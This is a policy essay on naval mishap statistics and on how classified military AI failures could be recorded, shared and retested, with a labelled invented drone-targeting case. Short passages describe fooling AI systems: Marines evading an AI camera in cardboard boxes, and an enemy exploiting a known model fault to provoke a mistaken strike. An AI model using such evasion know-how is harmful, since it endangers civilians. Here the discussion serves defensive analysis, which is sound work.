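The definition of a Class A mishap has changed several times. In the 1950s the Navy classified accidents by damage, not cost, and its worst damage category covered aircraft that it lost or had to scrap. The modern cost threshold was $1 million in fiscal 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and $2 million by fiscal 2014. It had reached $2.5 million by fiscal 2021.

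Raising the cost threshold for Class A mishaps removes some accidents from the count, while inflation and more expensive parts add others. In Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise*, the safety center attributed part of an earlier rise to the higher cost of components, which moved more incidents into Class A.

The Navy had nine flight mishaps in fiscal 2026 as of late August. Three were engine fires in F/A-18s that landed safely, one was a helicopter's hard landing aboard ship, and one was damage to an F-16 during an aborted takeoff. Nobody was hurt in these five. The other four include one at sea that the Navy describes only as involving "multiple aircraft." If only those four counted, the rate would be about 0.6 instead of 1.36.

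The rate also depends on which aircraft and events it includes. Adding drones and ground accidents to those nine flight mishaps gives 14 aviation mishaps and a rate of 2.12 for the same period. Totals also change after publication. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reported 14 Navy aviation mishaps for fiscal 2025, but the command's August 2026 slides list 12.

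The treatment of combat losses is a bigger problem for anyone studying automated weapons. The 1945 figure explicitly excludes them, and Rubel treats aircraft lost to enemy fire separately from mishaps. Friendly fire doesn't clearly fit either category. The command does not explain in its slides how it treats friendly fire, so it is unclear whether the fiscal 2025 count includes the Super Hornet that Gettysburg shot down. Task & Purpose noted that several incidents that year happened during combat operations in the Red Sea, so a mishap in a war zone can count.

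Counting that one jet would change the year's rate by about 0.13, well within the normal variation from year to year. The missile that narrowly missed the second jet would not count under any rule based on damage, because it caused no damage. A friendly-fire loss is also counted against the victim's fleet, so if the Navy counted the F/A-18 that a Patriot destroyed in 2003, naval aviation's rate would rise even though the Army had to fix the fault.

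### These accidents were mostly not secret

The Navy distributed its findings about ordinary crashes widely. Its safety center published two magazines, *Approach* for aircrew and *Mech* for maintainers, and the public could buy *Approach* from the government. A 2006 special issue printed mishap trends for each type of aircraft and allowed anyone to reprint them. The 2026 statistics still give the date, aircraft and outcome of each aviation mishap, but omit the locations of six of the Navy's 14 for operational security.

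The long fall in the rate is therefore evidence that a military can learn from failures its members are free to discuss. Full accident reports contained material the public never saw, such as privileged witness statements, so a military can withhold part of a report and still learn from it. But mechanics could read that a fuel valve had failed without being cleared for a special access program. Far fewer people can read about a classified fault in a missile's identification software, and the mishap rate provides almost no evidence of how well they learn from it.

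Even these openly available lessons did not spread easily across the Navy. After the 2017 collisions, including that of USS John S. McCain, the Navy broadly reviewed its surface fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Comprehensive Review Ignores Others' Lessons Learned* criticizes the review for not considering how naval aviation had overcome similar problems half a century earlier. Only one naval aviator was on the panel, apparently in a limited role. *Approach* was not secret from the surface fleet, but its sailors had no routine reason to read it.

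### Why a quiet decade proves little

The Navy gets about a million flight hours of evidence every year. But crews rarely fire most automated air-defense weapons, so a long period without a mistake may mean only that nobody used the weapon.

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of a serious error each time it fires. If the firings are independent, the chance of *n* firings without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

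(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large *n*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a small *n*, the exact value is slightly lower than 3/*n*.

| Uses without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
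| 1 million | 3 in 1 million |

The last row applies to the arresting gear on Enterprise. The gear had no disastrous errors in about a million settings, which is consistent with a rate of up to three in a million. Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million from the memories of experienced flight-deck officers and chiefs, who thought the whole fleet had had six or seven serious errors in 20 years. A carrier can reach a million settings because it may set the engines 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day.

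A missile battery that fires ten times in a decade, all correctly, could still have an error rate of 26 percent. The rate may be lower, and engineers may have other good reasons to trust the battery, but the clean record alone can't rule out a rate that high. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of 11 American Patriot engagements killed friendly aircrew. If the Army's later repairs had achieved nothing and the true rate remained 2 in 11, ten correct firings in a row would happen about 13 percent of the time. It would take 15 in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent.

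Those firings would also have to resemble the dangerous situation. Fifteen intercepts over an empty test range wouldn't show how Patriot behaves among returning friendly jets. Similarly, the 36 years between the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns provide much less than 36 years of evidence about Aegis crews under attack, because the crews spent most of that time on patrols where nobody attacked them. As with Patriot, a count of friendly aircraft wrongly labeled hostile would be more useful than the time between shootdowns.

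### Better signs that a lesson was learned

A funded repair is better evidence of learning than a year without mishaps because someone had to give up money for it. GAO described malfunctions in a valve system on the Navy's carrier catapults. For about nine years, the Navy repaired or replaced the parts that malfunctioned and relied on a built-in safety feature and on operators, who were told to suspend a launch at any sign of trouble. Then a malfunction caused the loss of an aircraft and its crew. The Navy added a backup system, gave operators more instructions, and designed a new electrical system, which its engineers were testing when GAO wrote its report.

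The Navy had years of valve malfunctions to learn from, but none would have appeared in the Class A rate before the crew died. Spending is only a partial sign of learning, because a program can spend heavily on the wrong fault, and some repairs, such as an instruction to restart a computer, cost almost nothing.

Retesting under the conditions that caused the failure is more convincing, and testers can make up for the shortage of real firings by creating as many examples as they need. For the fault on Gettysburg, the Navy could replay recorded tracks of returning jets with the data link down, IFF showing stale replies, and a new watch that has not been told about either problem. By the rule of three, about 300 independent trials without a mistaken engagement would show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate in those conditions was below 1 percent. Software can easily run that many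 replays, but a crew can't, and crews in a test know that something is about to happen. The test also has to be possible to fail. When staff rewrote events to suit the Patriot crews in 2006, they removed much of the test's value.

After a repair, the most useful sign is whether the same cause recurs, because a single repeat can show that a lesson did not last. A lack of repeats proves less, for the reasons in the table above. In the fiscal 2026 statistics, four of the Navy's 14 aviation mishaps were engine fires in F/A-18s, three in flight and one on deck, and a fifth mishap damaged an F/A-18's engine during maintenance. The summaries don't identify the causes, so these could be five unrelated faults. If investigators traced several of them to a part that the Navy had already replaced or redesigned, that would reveal more about its learning than the year's mishap rate.

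## Tracking failures of military AI under classification

Testers can recreate the conditions that misled USS Gettysburg's crew only because investigators recorded which equipment had failed and when. Programs that use artificial intelligence (AI) need a similar record of each failure, kept where later testers can find it. Most newer software uses machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out its rules.

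As of December 2026, the main public American rules require weapon programs to collect data and to retest after changes, but none clearly requires a program to tell other users of the same model that it has failed. A proposal that might require this was still pending in Congress in mid-November.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The central rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

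US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, human error and faulty human-machine interaction. A crew can therefore call an event a failure before anyone knows whether the person or the computer was at fault.

After a weapon's first operational tests, the program collects the data that the Pentagon's director of operational testing requires. Any further change to the weapon, including a repair, must undergo appropriate verification, validation, testing and evaluation. Testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

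But the directive doesn't require a program to warn anyone else who uses the same software. It names no shared database and doesn't specify who may read the data. It also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. That could leave out software such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which picks out possible targets for analysts, even though its mistakes can lead to an airstrike. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include functions that point out targets to operators, so the directive's coverage of such software depends largely on whether officials treat it as part of a weapon.

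Three senior officials must approve the design of the most autonomous weapons before formal development, then approve the weapon itself before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the weapon has a monitoring regime and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review, which appears to cover Patriot and Aegis, but the testing requirements still apply to them. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review (Breaking Defense, 2023).

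The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for putting its ethics principles into practice. Two of the principles are that AI must be "traceable", so that relevant personnel can audit its data sources and design, and "governable", so that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The accompanying toolkit, published in 2023, is a voluntary set of questions and worksheets for project teams, with steps for logging and continuous monitoring. A team that follows it will probably have better records but doesn't have to send them anywhere.

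A new version of the directive was due on September 3, 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that President Donald Trump also put the directive on a fixed annual review cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposed clearer definitions for it. No new version appears to be public.

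### The 2024 framework and what replaced it

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum-25 and a framework that had agencies list their high-impact uses of AI every year and monitor those systems in operation. Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

The new memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly, as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", data loss and spillage, including technical malfunctions. But no other clause in the public text uses the term. The definition may be there for the classified annex, which was due within 90 days, or it may be left over from an earlier draft. If the annex contains the operative clause, the rule on reporting AI failures is secret.

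The public text mostly gives other officials deadlines for writing rules. The White House budget office and the committee that sets security policy for national security systems were to issue a governance policy by September 3. It was to include "implementation and reporting requirements" and be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard testing methods for review by October 3. Who has to report a failure, and to whom, depends on the governance policy and the annex.

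The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the change by arguing that the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Neither argument is about tracking malfunctions. An agency could drop everything in the 2024 framework that officials considered ideological and still keep the yearly list, which would help it find out who uses a faulty model.

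The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, sets priorities, above all speed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the strategy's aim of an "AI-first" fighting force, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes its call for adoption at "wartime speed". A program manager whose model has failed would still have to consult the directive and her contracts to learn what to do next.

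### What Congress has passed and proposed

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI and required a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1513 orders a framework of security standards on subjects including incident reporting, tampering and theft, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in relevant procurement contracts, which would bind companies as well as officials.

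Both sections are mainly about security. A stolen model or poisoned training data would clearly be an incident, but an ordinary error, such as labeling a bus as a tank, might not be. According to LawAI, the act also requires a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses. Such assessments could find these errors before they do harm, but they are not a system for recording them afterward.

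Section 1501 of the House proposal for fiscal 2027 would write into permanent law a program to "report, track, analyze, and remediate" AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the program the first of its kind and noted that it would protect people who disclose incidents, but found other details vague. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, defines "covered incident" and uses "covered contractor" for companies that supply the department with frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models (U.S. Congress).

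Neither proposal was law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that the two chambers had yet to negotiate a final authorization act, and that the act's future was uncertain because control of Congress was about to change. Senator Tim Kaine expected the chambers to settle the act together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

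### Britain's rules

The British Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets requirements for governance, safety and assurance throughout an AI system's life. Each major part of the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

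The general duty to report comes from the Ministry of Defence's safety rules, which cover AI along with everything else. *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 10 Accident Incident Management and Emergency Response* (2023) says that all safety occurrences involving defense people, premises or equipment "must be reported and recorded" on the organization's own system. A September 2026 edition has replaced that text and still covers reporting, recording and investigation. *JSP 375 Chapter 16* counts near misses and unsafe conditions as occurrences, so the duty applies even when nobody is hurt.

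This duty to report is stronger than any in the public American rules, but it may not fit AI well. An image model that wrongly labels a warehouse as a barracks in an intelligence summary endangers people, though not in the way the term "safety occurrence" usually suggests. The ministry also names four recording systems as examples, including the air safety database. If the army, navy and air force all use one model, its failures could end up in separate databases.

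| Rule | Status | What counts | Who records it, and where | Must someone verify a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, update overdue | Any loss of intended function, including through human error | The program collects data; no shared database | Yes, by retesting the changed weapon |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Malfunctions and attacks, by definition only | Left to later policy and a classified annex | General testing duties only |
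| Fiscal 2026 act, Section 1513 | Law | Mainly security incidents | Left to a framework that will bind contractors | Left to the framework |
| Fiscal 2027 proposal, Section 1501 | Not passed by mid-November | "Covered" incidents and vulnerabilities | A new Pentagon program | It would have to remediate; checks unclear |
| British safety rules | In force | Accidents, near misses, unsafe acts and conditions | Each organization, on its own system | Air units must record closure |

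### What auditors have found

Neither GAO nor an inspector general seems to have published an audit of how well the Pentagon records AI failures. The best guide is GAO's 2022 audit of the department's system for recording cyber incidents. Staff had to enter each incident in a central database within 6 to 24 hours and update the entry as they learned more.

Militaries often did not learn internally from automation failures they kept secret. The Record's *Majority of DOD cyber incident reports are incomplete, GAO finds* (2022) reports that 91 percent of the department's cyber incident reports from 2015 to 2021 lacked a discovery date, and 68 percent did not show how the attack had arrived. The department could not always demonstrate that it had told the right leaders about critical incidents.

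The design of the database explains part of this. The Pentagon's manual listed 46 fields, but the software required only 13. Reporting system weaknesses was optional, and there was no field for the root cause. Staff could therefore complete every required field and still leave out the most useful information.

The same gaps would do more harm in an AI database. An analyst needs the discovery date to tell whether a fault began before or after a model update, and the cause to tell whether ten entries describe ten problems or one. But people would probably file fewer reports if the form had 46 compulsory fields, so the software should fill in as many as possible from its own logs.

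### One model in many programs

The 2026 memorandum directs agencies to make AI available across the national security enterprise "to support multiple missions where possible". The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department were to start joint exchanges of data and models by October 3, open to several separate secure networks. Two programs could easily end up using the same model even though their staffs are not allowed to talk to each other.

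Copies of a model are identical, so the same input will tend to produce the same mistake in all of them, whereas a mechanical fault usually shows up in some aircraft before others because parts wear differently. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, and 20 programs each use the model 1,000 times a month. Each program will see the fault about once every ten months. Over a year, the fault will appear about 24 times across all the programs, but any one program has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it twice, so most will take it for a fluke.

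Separate secret programs that use the same model can also seem to confirm each other's results independently. An analyst who doubts a target may ask whether another program's system identifies it too. If both systems use the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than she thinks, and compartmentalization may prevent her from learning that they share it.

A Pentagon rule that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test code to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers software development rather than AI in the field, but a similar record for every fielded system would show who has a faulty version. Nobody could easily establish this for Patriot's IFF faults because several organizations were each responsible for part of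 the problem.

### Failures the developer cannot see

A developer knows how it trained a model and has the tools to change it, but the military has the image or question on which the model failed. Fixing the model usually requires both. The image or question may be secret, and need-to-know and special access rules can keep it even from a company engineer with a clearance.

The government can work around this in several ways, all with drawbacks. It can clear a few of the developer's engineers and let them work on its own network. They would see the whole failure but could not explain it to the colleagues who train the next version, though they could perhaps ask for more infrared images of trucks without giving a reason. The government can also give the developer an unclassified imitation of the input that caused the failure, but this takes time to make and may not trigger the fault.

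An agency can also repair its own copy of the model with further training. That protects the secret best, but the developer's next version will not include the repair. The memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt open-source models, whose developers may have no contract or cleared staff. In that case, a repair inside government may be the only choice.

The September software rule involves the same trade-off. A commercial AI service may help write the Pentagon's proprietary software only if its supplier guarantees not to use the government's data or prompts to train models outside the department. The guarantee is sensible because prompts could reveal a weapon's design, but it also prevents the supplier from training its next public model directly on the mistakes its service makes in this work.

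### Updates that undo a repair

Retraining a model can change behavior that nobody meant to change, whereas engineers who correct a line of ordinary code can usually see which other functions depend on it. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem often creates others. When developers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more.

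An update or a change of supplier can also bring back an old fault. The memorandum tells agencies to speed up their adoption of the most advanced models from several vendors, so a program might replace its model often. A lesson tied to one company's product would be lost when the contract ended. It is safer to describe the fault by the input and the wrong answer, so that any later model can be tested for it.

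Even the same version of a model may behave differently on different hardware. Small drones have little computing power, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models available for them perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. A model could therefore pass a test on a server at headquarters but fail in the air.

### Errors that look like operator mistakes

When Maven makes targeting mistakes, it could be hard to tell whether the person or the machine was at fault. According to a US intelligence official cited by Steckler, Maven's targeting rate was fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, was part of the workflow. If one in 1,000 of those 5,000 targets were wrong, there would be five mistakes a day. A human would have approved each of these targets, so an investigator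 might conclude that an analyst had been careless.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that operators under time pressure approve a model's recommendations without properly checking them, and that a model in unfamiliar conditions can be wrong with high confidence and give no warning sign. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston may do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. The group also writes that recent American operations against Iran produced documented targeting errors. It does not show that a model caused any of them, and outsiders can't tell without the logs.

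The group draws too sharp a contrast between this and Patriot and Aegis, whose fixed rules engineers could trace after an accident. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes in 2003, and the tapes from USS Vincennes did not record what the captain's display had shown. An AI system that stores its inputs, version and settings can be easier to investigate in one respect, because engineers can rerun the same input on both that version and the previous one. They can often establish that the model erred, though they may not be able to explain why.

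### Why officials want tight control

The White House's main argument is about who controls the weapon. Under the 2026 memorandum, no company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A company that learned of a dangerous failure might withdraw or change its model mid-operation. The Pentagon and Anthropic had recently had a similar dispute over the limits the company wanted on the use of its model. But requiring approval for changes addresses this risk without hiding the failure from the developer.

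The argument that secrecy keeps adversaries from exploiting faults is stronger. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", including ways to exploit weaknesses in algorithms. This can be simple, as American Marines showed when they got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees. An enemy who learns about a fault in a widely used model can try to exploit it in every program that uses the model. Sharing a model among programs therefore makes warnings about its faults more useful and leaks more damaging.

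One way to decide how widely to report a fault is to ask whether it can appear by accident. If ordinary weather triggers it, every user is at risk now and an enemy may discover it just by watching, so the report should go to everyone who uses the model. If it takes a specially painted pattern that nobody would produce by chance, a wide warning prevents few accidents and tells more people how to exploit the fault, so the report can go to a small number of engineers.

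Officials also worry about paperwork. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, and an elaborate reporting system could also slow it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, agrees that the military changes too slowly but wants it to modernize testing and oversight rather than cut them, because soldiers will use AI widely only if they trust it. He also recommends feedback channels that reward candor.

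### An invented incident

The incident that follows is invented, including all its numbers. It shows what a workable record might contain and what each choice would cost.

Suppose a secret drone program uses an AI model to find missile launchers in infrared video. The model also serves 19 other programs, though the drone program's staff don't know this. One evening the model labels a truck as a launcher, and an analyst approves it as a target. A drone crew then notices people filling containers from the truck, which is carrying water, and calls off the strike. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, so the event would not count as a mishap of any class.

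The program's manager first suspects the evening shift, which has approved more false targets than any other. Instead of disciplining anyone, she has an engineer sort a month of logs by the conditions in which the model worked:

| When the model reported a launcher | Reports | Later found wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of sunset | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| At other times | 1,800 | 22 | 1.2% |
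| All | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

No one had worried about the overall figure of 3 percent. Around sunset, though, vehicles and the ground can reach nearly the same temperature, which blurs the vehicles' outlines in infrared images. The evening shift had simply been working when the model performed worst. When the engineer runs the same 200 images through the previous version, it gets only three wrong, so the latest update probably introduced the fault.

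This works only if the program logs each image, the model version, the model's answer and the analyst's decision, and if someone later checks the answers. That would be difficult. According to Steckler, an official on the Navy's surface-force AI task force said the service captures "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. A small drone may not be able to store much data. The log would also miss any launchers the model failed to detect, unless someone reviews a sample of the images it did not flag. Because the raw log would show what the United States was watching, it would be valuable to a spy and should stay inside the program.

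### Two versions of the record

The engineer writes a full record for the program and a shorter one that can leave it:

| Item | Full record, inside the program | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and the program's own settings | Name and version |
| Input | The images, the sensor and the drone's altitude | Infrared images taken from above |
| Time and place | Exact | Within 30 minutes of sunset |
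| Error | 38 of 200 reports wrong | Often reports tanker trucks as missile launchers |
| Consequence | A strike called off | Possible attack on civilians |
| Immediate advice | Rules for this program's analysts | Have a second person check, using another kind of sensor |

The shared record leaves out the sensor and the altitude, which another program may need to judge whether it has the same problem. That program's engineers could ask an intermediary cleared for both programs, though that is slow. The record includes the time of day because vague advice can fail, as the Patriot office's warning about "very long run times" did. An enemy who obtained the record would learn of a real weakness, but not which program had found it or where.

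Officials must also consider what several failure records reveal together. Ten records about infrared images taken from above, for example, would suggest that the model is used on drones. A central office could partly hide the pattern by rewriting the records in a common style and releasing them in batches. But batching could delay a warning by a month, so urgent records would have to be released individually.

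### Warning the other users

Two days after the canceled strike, a classification official approves the shared record for release at the Secret level. The warning goes out before anyone has a fix, as happens under the Air Force's hazard rules.

One way to warn the 19 other programs is for a central office to keep a list of every program that uses the model and send each one the warning. The office would then know which programs had received it and could follow up with those that didn't answer. But the list would be among the most sensitive documents in the government, since it would name secret programs and show what software they rely on.

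Alternatively, the office could post warnings by model and version, and each program could check them every week without identifying itself. This would avoid creating a dangerous list of users, but nobody could confirm that every user had checked. As a compromise, each service's special access office could hold the list for its own programs and tell the central office only how many had acknowledged the warning, without naming them.

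An enemy who obtained the Secret warning could park water tankers near a hospital at dusk to try to provoke a strike, or use them to swamp analysts with false targets. The warning's advice makes that harder, because a second person with a different sensor would probably recognize the trucks. Delaying the warning until a repair was ready would keep this trick from the enemy, but the advice already largely defeats it, and the delay would leave 19 programs exposed to an accident.

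The developer gets an unclassified version of the failure report, which describes the model misidentifying tanker trucks in infrared images taken from above around sunset. The company already knows it sells to the Pentagon, so this reveals little. The company's engineers can rent an aircraft, film ordinary trucks at dusk and retrain the model without seeing the military's images. But they may solve a slightly different problem from the one the drones have, so the retrained model needs testing.

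### A test for every copy

The drone program can't share its images, so a government laboratory makes 300 substitutes from unclassified footage of tanker trucks at sunset. It first runs them through the faulty version of the model. If that version makes no more mistakes than usual, the substitutes don't trigger the fault, and the laboratory must start again because any model would pass the test.

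The faulty version gets 57 of the 300 wrong, matching its 19 percent error rate in the field. A model that had returned to the normal rate of 1.2 percent would get about four wrong, so the laboratory sets the passing score at eight mistakes or fewer. A repaired model would fail by chance only about 1 percent of the time, and one that still made mistakes 5 percent of the time would pass about once in 30 attempts. A larger test would distinguish the two better but take longer to make.

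Each program runs the test on its own equipment, since a model can behave differently on a drone than on a server. It reports only the version it tested and whether that version passed. The laboratory keeps another set of images that the developer never sees. Otherwise the developer could train the model on the test and get a perfect score without fixing anything.

The images pose a moderate secrecy risk, because anyone who steals them learns which trucks confuse the old version. A theft matters less as more programs install the repair. The time required may be a bigger drawback, since each of the twenty programs must find somebody to run the test, and some get equipment back from the field only every few months.

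The test then stays in use. The following spring the developer releases a faster model, and military programs want it immediately. It gets 31 of the test's 300 images wrong because the company retrained it on a different mix of images. Without the test, the fault would have returned with the new model, and analysts who had just stopped double-checking trucks at sunset would have had no reason to start again.

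### Closing the record

Of the 20 programs, 14 pass the test with the repaired version and four fail it because they have trained their own copies further. Of the two that don't answer, one has switched to another company's model and the other is aboard a ship that has not connected to the network for weeks. The record stays open until the four failing programs pass and the ship tests its copy or stops using it.

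An official who manages neither the model nor any of the programs decides when to close the case. This person could come from the Pentagon's testing office and would need access to several compartments, which few testers have. The drone program also has to supply a month of new logs. At the old rate, 200 reports at sunset would contain about 38 mistakes. If the new logs contain two or three mistakes in that many reports, the repair works in the field as well as in the test.

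Program managers would have reasons to close records early, especially before a funding decision. Congress could watch for this by tracking the number of open records and the age of the oldest in each service. An enemy would learn from these figures that American models have faults, which it surely assumes already. The figures could embarrass a service that reports honestly while a less candid one appears to have no problems. Auditors with clearances would have to compare the records with the logs in a few programs each year, starting with those that report nothing.
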